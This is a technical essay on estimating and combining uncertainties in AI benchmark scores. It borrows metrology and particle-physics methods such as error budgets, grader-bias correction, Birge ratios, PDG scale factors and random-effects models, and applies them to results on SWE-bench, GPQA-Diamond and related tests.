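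There are two ways to find these standard uncertainties. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations, such as the standard deviation of the 23 LiveMCPBench scores. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a manufacturer's specification, published measurements or experience with similar equipment. The labels refer only to how someone obtained the figure, so a systematic error can have a Type A uncertainty if someone has measured it in an experiment. NIST warns that Type A evaluations based on limited data aren't necessarily more reliable than well-founded Type B ones.

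Often the only information about an error is that it lies somewhere between −a and +a. The standard assumption is that every value in that range is equally likely. The variance is then the average of x² over the range:

u² = (1/2a) ∫ x² dx from −a to a = a²/3, so u = a/√3.

Here a is the half-width of the range, so if two settings give scores up to 6 points apart, a is 3 and u is 1.7 points. If values near the middle are more likely, a triangular distribution may fit better, and u is then a/√6.

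The combined standard uncertainty u_c comes from

u_c² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼrᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ,

where the second sum covers each pair of sources once. The coefficient cᵢ is how much the result changes when source i changes by one unit, so it equals 1 for an error already expressed in points of the score. The correlation rᵢⱼ runs from −1 to 1. If the sources are independent, the second sum is zero and the uncertainties add in quadrature, as the sides of a right-angled triangle do. The largest source then dominates: uncertainties of 3 points and 1 point combine to 3.2.

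Correlation between errors can greatly change the combined uncertainty. Suppose an engineer calibrates ten resistors against the same reference, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. Any error in the reference affects all ten in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total resistance is 1 ohm. Adding the ten uncertainties in quadrature would give 0.32 ohms. Errors in AI evaluations can be correlated too. An evaluator who uses an old scaffold may also use an old programming interface, and both may lower the score.

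### The sources of error in an AI evaluation

A study of benchmarking in Epoch AI's newsletter describes the choices that affect a score and reports how large several of the effects are. For the science test GPQA-Diamond, four popular code libraries word the questions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Across several prompts and temperatures, the open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80%. These differences weren't statistically significant, because the test has only 198 questions, and scores also varied about this much when the implementation stayed the same.

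Scaffolds had a much larger effect. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15.

The programming interface the evaluator uses to send requests to the model also affects scores. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and a widely used standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Both developers have an interest in showing their preferred interface at its best.

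Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting providers, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short or rejected requests when traffic was heavy. At one provider, the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason didn't reach the model, so it performed equally well at all three levels. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this study, which it normally avoids in its published scores, so the differences are larger than a careful evaluator would see.

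An evaluator should find faults like these and rerun the affected questions, not include them in the error budget. Subtler differences between providers may remain, and recording the provider's name doesn't reveal their size. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, points out that measuring them requires an experiment designed to compare providers.

An agent's score can depend on its execution environment, the computer system in which it works. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, and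 any change in the score was within the noise. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points, partly because the model could install large software packages and run memory-intensive programs.

The strictest and loosest limits therefore test somewhat different abilities, so a definition of the measurand should include the limits. The effect also depends on the test. On SWE-bench, giving the model five times the memory raised its score by only 1.5 points. Evaluators can sometimes remove this source of error almost entirely. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses resource levels chosen with Anthropic's method so that they don't affect the final scores, and it now allows eight hours for every task.

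Automated graders can be a larger source of error than any of these. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates that on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, differences in how lenient the graders are account for over 94% of the variance of a model's average score in the default set-up. Anand analysed 350,000 grades given by nine language models and found that graders also differ in which AI systems they favour. With n_j graders, these preferences add σ²/n_j to the variance of a system's score, where σ² is the variance of the preferences. Adding questions doesn't reduce this term.

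The table converts the measured ranges into standard uncertainties by dividing each range by 2√3.

| Source of error | Measured range | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | 6 points on GPQA-Diamond | None beyond sampling noise |
| Scaffold | 11 points (GPT-5) and 15 points (Kimi K2 Thinking) on SWE-bench Verified | 3.2 and 4.3 points |
| Programming interface | 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, 23 on tau-bench | 0.9 and 6.6 points |
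| Model provider | Varies by model | Measure after fixing faults |
| Execution environment | 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 1.5 on SWE-bench | 1.7 and 0.4 points |
| Automated grader | Varies by grader and model | Correct first, then use the uncertainty of the correction |

These figures come from different tests and models, so the column's total is not a valid error budget. Each budget needs figures for its own test, preferably for the same model.

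### A budget for one score

Suppose that a model scores 70% on 500 coding tasks. The evaluator wants to know how well it would do with any reasonable scaffold and either of two programming interfaces. The measured ranges for SWE-bench Verified give this budget:

| Source of error | Half-width a | Standard uncertainty u | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tasks | | √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 2.0 points | 4.2 |
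| Scaffold | 5.5 points | 5.5/√3 = 3.2 points | 10.1 |
| Interface | 1.5 points | 1.5/√3 = 0.9 points | 0.75 |
| Combined | | 3.9 points | 15.0 |

The combined uncertainty is nearly twice the sampling uncertainty. If a second evaluator got 78% on its own set of 500 tasks, the 8-point gap would be 2.9 times its standard uncertainty when only sampling error is counted, and the results would seem to conflict. When the combined uncertainty is used, the gap is only 1.5 times its standard uncertainty, provided both evaluators have error budgets like this one and chose their scaffolds independently.

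The budget also shows where more work would help. The scaffold accounts for two-thirds of the variance. If both evaluators used the same scaffold and made it part of the measurand, the combined uncertainty would fall from 3.9 to 2.2 points. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce it only to 3.6 points, and removing the interface's contribution would reduce it only to 3.8.

The scaffold figure depends heavily on judgement. The combined uncertainty would be 4.9 points with the 15-point range for Kimi K2 Thinking, or 3.2 points with the 11-point range and a triangular distribution. The calculation also assumes that another scaffold is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, which is wrong if the evaluator used a weak scaffold and so under-elicited the model.

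An error budget should not count the same error twice. A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a sampling uncertainty of 3.0 points, which is enough to explain the 6-point range across prompts without any effect from the prompts. The budget's sampling line already includes that noise. Adding the range as a separate source of error, with a standard uncertainty of 3/√3, or 1.7 points, would count the noise again and raise the combined uncertainty from 3.9 to 4.2 points.

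The prompts may still have a small effect that Epoch AI's test couldn't detect. To estimate it, an evaluator could run each prompt many times, calculate the variance of the prompts' average scores and subtract the variance expected from random error. If the result is zero or negative, there is no evidence that the error budget needs a separate line for prompts. Random error may also make the 11-point range for scaffolds slightly too large, since it tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

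### Correcting a biased grader

When an evaluator knows the size and direction of a systematic error, NIST recommends correcting for it. The budget then includes the uncertainty of the correction. Keeping the biased score and widening its uncertainty would leave the interval centred on a value the evaluator knows is wrong.

Anand found that when graders compared two answers side by side, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often if its answer came first. An evaluator can easily cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

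A grader that marks each answer right or wrong can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If θ is the model's true accuracy, the grader will on average pass a fraction

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term covers correct answers that it rightly passes, and the second covers wrong answers that it lets through. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines for AI graders:

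θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/J, where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1.

The number J measures how well the grader distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

Suppose that people check a grader against 200 correct and 200 wrong answers. It passes 95% of the correct ones and fails 80% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.75. If it passes 70% of a model's answers on a 500-question test, the corrected accuracy is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75, or 66.7%. The standard uncertainty is

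u(θ) = √( u(p)² + (1 − θ)²u(q₀)² + θ²u(q₁)² ) / J.

In this case u(p) is 2.0 points, u(q₀) is 2.8 points and u(q₁) is 1.5 points, so u(θ) is 3.3 points. The correction moves the result from 70.0 ± 2.0 to 66.7 ± 3.3. The uncertainty is larger because the evaluator has only estimated how often the grader makes mistakes.

The correction becomes unreliable when J is small, because every uncertainty is divided by J. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only about 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, where the correction would multiply the uncertainties roughly elevenfold. A grader's error rates can therefore depend on whose answers it grades. Fiedler also found a case in which using the same error rates for both models made the worse model look better, with an interval that excluded the true value. Before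 comparing two models, an evaluator should measure the grader's errors on answers from each of them.

Results from a more accurate grader show a similar problem. Tool-Veritas, a test that Vaghasiya and colleagues built, mostly checks whether an agent made the required changes to files and databases. Over 420 attempts by six models, it gave a pass rate of 82.4%, while experts passed 86.9%. Every disagreement was a success that the test marked as a failure. Adding 4.5 points would correct the overall average but give wrong results for individual models, because the test and the experts agreed on all 70 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and disagreed on six of the 70 by GPT-4o-mini.

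When faulty tasks cause the errors, evaluators can often fix the tasks and rerun the test. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After the tasks were repaired, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking barely changed. Comparing different evaluators' results would not have revealed this error, because it affected everyone who used that version.

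### When the sources of error interact

The main objection to these budgets is that quadrature assumes the effects simply add up. In practice, the effect of one setting may depend on another. For example, a scaffold and a programming interface might each be able to preserve a model's reasoning between steps. The model does well as long as one of them does so, and badly if neither does. In an invented test, the scores might be:

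| | Interface preserves reasoning | Interface discards reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold preserves reasoning | 70% | 69% |
| Scaffold discards reasoning | 69% | 55% |

If an evaluator starts from the top left and changes one setting at a time, each change lowers the score by 1 point. Treating each drop as a range gives two standard uncertainties of 0.3 points, which combine to 0.4. But the standard deviation of the four scores is 6.2 points. The error budget leaves out most of the variation because the evaluator never tried the combination in which both settings discard reasoning.

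Two studies found evidence that settings interact in practice. In SafetyRepro, which tested three small models on five benchmarks, interactions accounted for 41% to 54% of the variance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 safety test results and found that the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained about 3.2 times as much variance as the scaffold's average effect. A scaffold's average effect on safety scores is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a particular benchmark.

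*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared several scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Giving the agent worked examples was one of the two best options for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the second worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. But each task is worth 6.7 points, so chance could explain much of this pattern.

The interaction between model and scaffold can shift a benchmark score by several points even when it explains little of the variance in results on individual tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes only about 1% of that variance on agent leaderboards to the interaction, compared with about 33% to the difficulty of the tasks. If a model passes 70% of tasks, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and 1% of it corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.0021, or 4.6 percentage points. Averaging over 500 tasks greatly reduces the effect of task difficulty but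 doesn't reduce the interaction, because the same model and scaffold produce every result.

Evaluators can measure interactions with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of settings. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses this design to test several models on medical tasks, with each harness and several repeated runs. It treats a score as the sum of four parts and a constant:

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε.

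Here μ is the overall mean, α is the effect of the model and β is the effect of the harness. The interaction γ is the average score for one combination of model and harness minus (μ + α + β), and ε is the variation between repeated runs. Without repeated runs, an evaluator can't distinguish γ from ε. When every combination has the same number of runs, the sums of squares for α, β, γ and ε add up exactly to the total. The evaluator can then give the interaction its own line in the error budget and still add the lines in quadrature.

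In the invented example, the scaffold and the interface each shift scores by an average of 3.75 points above or below the mean, and their interaction shifts them by 3.25 points either way. Added in quadrature, these three effects give 6.2 points, which is the standard deviation of the four scores.

The evaluator also has to decide which settings to count as sources of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions and prompts as random samples from larger populations, so variation between them adds to the uncertainty. It counts different agent harnesses as different prompts. It treats the temperature and the model as fixed, because people usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise to other temperatures or models.

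The number of evaluations in a factorial experiment grows quickly as settings are added. Six settings with two options each make 64 combinations, and running each combination three times takes 192 full evaluations. A well-chosen half of the combinations is enough to estimate every average effect and every interaction between two settings, provided that interactions among larger groups of settings are negligible. Evaluators can also run fewer evaluations by testing only the settings with the largest effects.

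The results may not apply to the next model, since the effects of scaffolds and graders can differ between models. An evaluator who reuses interaction estimates from an older model should either increase the uncertainty or repeat a few of the combinations with the new model.

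## Testing for disagreement and widening the stated uncertainty

An error budget includes only the errors the evaluator has thought of. When several evaluators test the same model, the scatter of their results shows whether the budgets have left something out. Physicists check for this with the chi-squared statistic. If the results scatter too widely, the simplest remedy is to keep the weighted average and increase its uncertainty.

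In the invented example below, evaluators A to E each measured the percentage of tasks that the same model solved. Evaluator E gave the model a larger compute budget and made many more attempts, so its stated uncertainty is smaller.

| Evaluator | Score (%) | Share of the weight | Distance from the average, in standard uncertainties | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 ± 3 | 8% | −4.7 | 21.8 |
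| B | 55 ± 3 | 8% | −3.7 | 13.4 |
| C | 58 ± 3 | 8% | −2.7 | 7.1 |
| D | 54 ± 3 | 8% | −4.0 | 16.0 |
| E | 71 ± 1 | 69% | +5.0 | 25.0 |

The weighted average is 66.0%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.8 points. Four of the five evaluators scored at least 8 points below it.

### The chi-squared test and the Birge ratio

Chi-squared is the sum of the last column:

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²/uᵢ².

To judge whether a value is large, one has to know what chance alone would produce. Suppose that N independent results all measure a true value μ and have correctly stated uncertainties. Each (xᵢ − μ)²/uᵢ² then averages 1, so their sum averages N. That sum also splits exactly into two parts:

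Σ (xᵢ − μ)²/uᵢ² = χ² + (x̄ − μ)²/u(x̄)².

The last term averages 1 because u(x̄) is the standard deviation of x̄. χ² therefore averages N − 1, which is called the number of degrees of freedom.

Five results should therefore give a χ² of about 4, which would exceed 9.5 by chance only 5% of the time. In the example, χ² is 83.3, and the probability of a value at least that large arising by chance is about 3 in 10¹⁷.

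The Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge, who proposed the test in 1932, is √(χ²/(N − 1)). Here it is √(83.3/4), or 4.6, so the results scatter 4.6 times as widely as expected from their stated uncertainties.

The test is weak when there are few results, as is usual for an AI model. If two evaluators both state half of their real uncertainty, a test at the 5% level will detect the understatement only about a third of the time, rising to about two-thirds with five evaluators. Passing the test with only two or three evaluators is therefore poor evidence that their error budgets are complete.

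A failed test doesn't identify why the results disagree. The scatter can be too large because the real variances exceed the stated ones or because the results have different expected values (Kacker, Kessel and Sommer, 2010, *Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide*). In AI evaluation, different expected values would mean that the evaluators measured different quantities.

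### The Particle Data Group's procedure

The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) gives the best-known rules for what to do next. The group works through these steps for each property of a particle:

1. Add each experiment's statistical and systematic errors in quadrature, then calculate the weighted average and its uncertainty.
2. Calculate χ² and divide it by N − 1.
3. If the result is 1 or less and the data have no known problems, accept the average as it is.
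4. If it is above 1, but not greatly so, multiply the uncertainty of the average by the scale factor S = √(χ²/(N − 1)), which is the Birge ratio.
5. If it is very large, either publish no average or publish one with an educated guess at its uncertainty.

The group reasons that a large χ² probably means at least one experiment has underestimated its error. Since it doesn't know which one, it assumes they all did by the same factor, S. Multiplying every input uncertainty by S brings χ² down to N − 1 and makes the uncertainty of the average S times larger. The average doesn't change, because all the weights shrink in the same proportion. A reader who disagrees with the widening can undo it by dividing the stated uncertainty by S.

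If two results differ by d and have equal uncertainties u, χ² is d²/(2u²) and S is d/(u√2). Multiplying the uncertainty of their average, u/√2, by S gives d/2, which is half the gap and doesn't depend on u. For the two laboratories that measured masses of 100.2 ± 0.1 g and 101.2 ± 0.2 g, S is 4.5, which widens the uncertainty of their average from 0.09 g to a more believable 0.4 g.

An imprecise result hardly affects the average but can distort S. The group therefore calculates S using only experiments whose uncertainties are below a cutoff, which it describes as arbitrary:

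δ₀ = 3√N × u(x̄).

In the five-evaluator example, δ₀ is 5.6 points, so all five results count toward S. If a sixth evaluator reported 60 ± 10, the average would barely move, but including the new result in S would reduce S from 4.6 to 4.1, even though the other five results would agree no better than before. The cutoff, now 6.1 points, excludes the new result from S because of its uncertainty of 10 points. More often, the group leaves very imprecise measurements out of the average altogether.

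The procedure widens the uncertainty on the example's average from 66.0 ± 0.8 to 66.0 ± 3.8. The wider range, 62.2% to 69.8%, still contains none of the five results. The nearest is E's, 5 points above the average, and the next is C's, 8 points below.

If the capability threshold is 60%, for example, the average is more than seven standard uncertainties above it before widening and 1.6 after. Widening makes the conclusion less certain, but it can't move the average below the threshold, even though four of the five evaluators reported scores below 60%.

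To make such cases visible, the group also publishes an "ideogram" if at least three experiments are below the cutoff and χ² per degree of freedom exceeds 1.25. This plot draws a bell curve for each measurement and adds the curves together. For the five evaluators, it would have a tall, narrow peak at 71%, a lower and broader one near 55%, and almost nothing at 66%.

With χ² at 21 times its expected value, giving no average seems the better option here. The group often does this for partial-wave analyses, in which physicists infer the properties of short-lived particles from scattering data. Different techniques applied to the same data give different answers, so the group publishes a range that probably includes the true value. AI evaluators who run the same tasks with different scaffolds are in a similar position. For the five evaluators, a range of 52% to 71%, with each one's score and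 compute budget listed, would be more informative than 66.0 ± 3.8.

These rules come from the 2024 edition. They appear in the introduction, which is marked as revised on the contents page of the current edition (Takahashi, 2026, in *Reviews, Tables & Plots*), so anyone applying them should check the newer text.

### How CODATA expands uncertainties

CODATA, the Committee on Data of the International Science Council, recommends values for physical constants such as the mass of the electron. Many experiments depend on several constants, so CODATA fits nearly all of the constants together. *CODATA recommended values of the fundamental physical constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest fit, the 2022 adjustment. It used 133 pieces of input data to determine 79 constants, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom.

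At first χ² was 109.6 with 54 degrees of freedom, which gives a Birge ratio of 1.42. (CODATA's *Report for the 26th meeting of the Consultative Committee for Units* gave a preliminary figure of 1.40.) Chance would produce a ratio of 1.42 or more about 9% of the time with five results, but only 0.001% of the time with 54 degrees of freedom. A Birge ratio therefore means little without the number of results.

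Eight of the 133 inputs accounted for about 70% of χ². CODATA expanded the uncertainties of the groups of inputs that disagreed and then repeated the fit, whereas the Particle Data Group would have scaled the final uncertainties. CODATA multiplied the uncertainties by 1.7 for the energy levels of hydrogen and similar atoms, and by 2.5 for data on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. This reduced χ² to 44.2.

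CODATA sometimes has reason to doubt a single experiment. In one measurement of magnetic moments in hydrogen molecules, the fitted curves visibly disagreed with the data, so CODATA multiplied the experiment's uncertainty by 4.0. The widened uncertainty corresponds to locating the centre of the signal to about a tenth of its width.

The gravitational constant, G, doesn't depend on any of the other constants, so CODATA calculates it separately as a weighted average of 16 measurements. These disagree badly, with the two furthest from the average lying 7.75 and 6.80 standard uncertainties away. CODATA requires every input to lie within two standard uncertainties of its fitted value, so it multiplied all 16 uncertainties by 3.9, the same factor as in 2018. The Birge ratio before this expansion was about 3.6, so the Particle Data Group's rule would have given almost the same factor.

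The recommended value of the gravitational constant, G, is an average of 16 measurements and has an uncertainty of 22 parts per million. The two most precise measurements each have a stated uncertainty of only 12 parts per million. The larger uncertainty for the average seems right, because those two results come from the same paper and differ by 2.7 times the standard uncertainty of their difference.

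Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor leaves a weighted average unchanged, but expanding only some of them changes the weights and can shift the average. In the five-evaluator example, a common factor of 2.5 puts every result within two standard uncertainties of the average and gives 66.0 ± 2.1. χ² is still 13.3, and chance would produce a value that high only 1% of the time, so CODATA might well go further. Multiplying only E's uncertainty by 8 also meets the requirement, but gives 55.3 ± 1.5. The 11-point difference comes entirely from a judgement about which evaluators' uncertainties to distrust.

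### What widening assumes

Multiplying the uncertainty of an average by S rests on four premises:

- All the results measure the same quantity.
- The results are independent of one another.
- Every evaluator has understated its uncertainty by the same factor.
- Errors are as likely to make a score too high as too low.

The example probably doesn't meet the assumption that all five scores measure the same quantity, because E's larger compute budget changes what its score measures. Even if all five had used the same budget, the assumption of a common factor would be hard to accept.

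Evaluators A to D agree with one another, with a χ² of 2.1 on 3 degrees of freedom, slightly less than expected. If they had all understated their uncertainties by a factor of 4.6, each one's real uncertainty would be almost 14 points, and four such results would fall this close together less than 1% of the time. The scatter that produced S comes from the gap between E and the rest, not from evaluators generally claiming too much precision.

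There is also a more general reason to doubt a common factor in AI evaluation. Suppose that an evaluator states only a sampling uncertainty u, as is usual, and omits a systematic error, such as the effect of its scaffold, with a standard uncertainty of s. The real uncertainty is √(u² + s²), so the evaluator has understated it by a factor of

√(1 + s²/u²).

This factor is larger when u is smaller. In the earlier budget for a coding test, the scaffold and the programming interface together contributed 3.3 points. If each of the five evaluators had left out an error of that size, A to D would have understated their uncertainties by a factor of 1.5 and E by a factor of 3.4.

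The evaluator who made the most attempts would then have the most misleading uncertainty and the largest weight, and scaling would not change that weight. E could raise its share of the average from 69% towards 100% by running the same flawed set-up many more times. The premise is more reasonable when evaluators run similar numbers of tasks, because including an omitted error of the same size for each evaluator would then increase all their uncertainties about equally.

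Particle physicists have less of a problem with this because, according to the Particle Data Group, the statistical errors in its data are often at least as large as the systematic errors, and statistical errors are easier to estimate. Systematic errors mostly dominate in measurements of constants such as G. Evaluations of AI agents look more like those measurements, because the scaffold alone accounted for two-thirds of the variance in the coding budget.

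Some physicists also want to replace the scale factor. *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (Erler and Ferro-Hernandez, 2020) proposes a method for discrepant data based on a more general statistical framework. Another option is a random-effects model, which adds the same variance to every result and so reduces the weight of an evaluator like E.

The argument for the scale factor is that it needs only the results themselves. The group presents it as an admission of ignorance, for use when nobody can tell which measurements are wrong, and expects readers to treat a large S as a warning. The group's averages have also held up fairly well. Plots of its recommended values over the decades mostly show increasing precision around values consistent with the earliest data, with an occasional large jump. But that record depends on selecting the data carefully before averaging. The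 group cites the physicist Barry Taylor, who compared several algorithms for inconsistent data and concluded that the choice of algorithm matters less than the choice of data.

### An objection to the test, and a pairwise alternative

Kacker, Kessel and Sommer object to the chi-squared test. It assumes that each uncertainty is the known standard deviation of the values an experiment would give if repeated many times. But under the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, a standard uncertainty describes what is known about the quantity, including judgements about systematic errors that would stay the same in every repetition. In the best laboratories, random variation is usually a very small part of the total uncertainty. Kacker and colleagues therefore call it a misuse to put these uncertainties into the Birge test, although metrologists have done so for years and official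 guidance on comparing national institutes recommends it.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Classical and Bayesian Interpretation of the Birge Test of Consistency* (Kacker, Forbes and colleagues, 2008), is more favorable to the test. It shows that, under standard assumptions about prior knowledge, the test's p-value equals the Bayesian probability that the real variances are no larger than the stated ones. The test therefore doesn't depend on one school of statistics, but it still requires the stated variances to refer to the scatter of results, which is the point at issue.

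The objection is weaker for the AI scores that evaluators publish now, because an uncertainty like the ± 2.0 that CAISI gave for GLM-5.2 describes sampling variation, which is what Birge had in mind. If evaluators adopt full error budgets, as they should, their uncertainties will be the kind that Kacker and colleagues say the test can't handle.

The alternative they recommend comes from the international vocabulary of metrology and compares two results at a time. Two results are compatible if

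ζ = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂² − 2r u₁u₂) ≤ κ,

where r is the correlation between their errors and κ is a threshold, by convention 2. A set of results is compatible if every pair in it passes. Kacker and colleagues regard κ as a matter for agreement between the interested parties, because they have to accept the economic consequences of the choice. For two uncorrelated results and κ = 2, the verdict is practically the same as that of a Birge test at the 5% level, so the change is mainly one of interpretation.

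The Birge ratio of 4.6 shows only that the five evaluators' results are inconsistent. With more than two results, the pairwise test also shows which ones conflict. Of the ten pairs, the six among A to D all have a ζ of 1.4 or less, while the four that include E range from 4.1 to 6.0. The conflict is therefore between E and the other four, but the test can't show which side is in error.

The conventional threshold of 2 gives too many false alarms when every pair in a large set is compared. If five independent results have equal and correctly stated uncertainties, at least one of the ten pairwise differences will exceed twice its standard uncertainty about 27% of the time. Raising the threshold to about 2.7 would reduce that to 5%.

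### Developers' scores against Epoch AI's

Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond comparison provides real pairs of scores to test. It covers eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference divided by Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 ± 3.2 | 0.5 |
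| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 ± 3.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 ± 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 ± 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 ± 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 ± 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 ± 2.7 | −1.0 |

The scores in every pair are compatible by a wide margin. Epoch AI used only its own standard error and treated its score as the baseline, so the last column doesn't include the developers' uncertainties. Including them would make the ratios even smaller.

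The two sets of scores agree more closely than expected. If the developers' uncertainties were about the same size as Epoch AI's and the errors were independent, the two scores for a model would typically differ by 3.8 points, but they typically differ by 1.7. Under those assumptions, agreement this close would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This is probably because both sides used the same 198 questions, so luck in the choice of questions affected both scores alike. The correlation r in the formula for ζ is therefore well above zero (about 0.8 would fit these differences), and leaving it out makes the test too likely to miss real disagreements.

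A lenient test can miss a small bias that all the developers share. Six of the seven developers other than Mistral, whose score came from an outside evaluator and was endorsed by the company, reported higher scores than Epoch AI found. The seven scores exceed Epoch AI's by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard uncertainty of 0.4, and an average that far from zero would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If Mistral is included, the excess falls to 0.7 ± 0.6, which is unremarkable. Developers may have chosen slightly favourable settings, but seven models is a small sample, and a 1-point bias would rarely affect a decision.

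Scores on SWE-bench Verified can be much further apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 for developers* reports that GPT-5.1 solved 76.3% of the problems. The model ran at the high reasoning setting on all 500 problems, according to the results table in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*. Epoch AI's figure was 68%, according to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which cites a thread by Epoch AI.

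The binomial formula gives standard uncertainties of 1.9 points for OpenAI's score and 2.1 points for Epoch AI's. The 8.3-point difference is 2.9 times its standard uncertainty, so the results are incompatible at the usual threshold. The two tests shared most of their problems, so the real ratio is probably higher.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the evaluation method in enough detail to rule out some explanations. Epoch AI used 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 didn't run reliably on its systems. Even if GPT-5.1 had solved all 16 for OpenAI, leaving them out would lower OpenAI's score by only 0.8 points. Epoch AI also limits how many tokens a model may use, but it has seen models reach the limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

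Faults in the benchmark don't explain the gap either. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "flawed", and OpenAI says in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it stopped reporting these scores because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. But GPT-5.1 had the same training whoever tested it.

That leaves the scaffold as the most likely cause, which is also gu-log's explanation. Epoch AI's scaffold is a simple loop that shows the model its remaining token budget after each turn. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly for unchanged models.

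The Particle Data Group's procedure would combine the two scores into 72.6 ± 4.1, with an uncertainty about half the gap between them. An error budget handles the conflict better. If both scores are treated as measurements of how well GPT-5.1 does with any reasonable scaffold, adding the scaffold and interface uncertainties from the earlier coding budget makes the two scores compatible.

Evaluators can compare results more precisely if they agree on the scaffold first. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety tested GPT-5.4 on a harder set of coding problems. It reproduced OpenAI's reported scores when it ran the model in OpenAI's own Codex agent.

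## Estimating the variation between evaluators

A random-effects model treats disagreement as a sign that every evaluator has its own offset. It estimates the typical size of these offsets and adds it to each result's uncertainty. Unlike the scale factor, this changes the weights, so it can move the average.

### Dark uncertainty

Even careful laboratories leave some errors out of their uncertainty estimates. Thompson and Ellison (2011), in *Dark uncertainty*, compared the standard uncertainties that chemists calculate for a range of analytical methods with the variation in results between laboratories. The calculated uncertainties were generally much smaller. The missing part is called dark uncertainty, by analogy with dark matter, because it shows up only when someone compares results from different laboratories.

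The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012), a brief for chemists, gives two main reasons why laboratories' results differ by more than their stated uncertainties explain. Important sources of error are easy to overlook, and people may unconsciously favour information that makes their uncertainty look small. The first reason is enough to explain the same problem in AI scores, because their published margins usually cover only sampling error.

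### The random-effects model

Koepke and Possolo (2019), in *Consensus Building*, describe the model that NIST uses to combine results from several laboratories. Applied to evaluators, it is

xᵢ = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ.

Here xᵢ is evaluator i's result, μ is the consensus value, λᵢ is the evaluator's own effect, and εᵢ is its measurement error, with standard deviation uᵢ. The effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, whose standard deviation τ is the dark uncertainty. Each result therefore has variance uᵢ² + τ².

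The scatter of the results provides an estimate of τ. Let wᵢ = 1/uᵢ² be the ordinary weights. As before, χ² splits into two parts:

χ² = Σwᵢ(xᵢ − μ)² − (Σwᵢ)(x̄ − μ)².

If each result has a variance of uᵢ² + τ², the first part averages N + τ²Σwᵢ and the second averages 1 + τ²Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ. Setting the observed χ² equal to the difference and solving for τ² gives the DerSimonian–Laird estimator, named after two statisticians who developed it for clinical trials:

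τ² = ( χ² − (N − 1) ) / ( Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ ).

If the answer is negative, the results scatter less than expected and τ is set to zero. The new weights are 1/(uᵢ² + τ²), and the formulas for the weighted average and its uncertainty stay the same.

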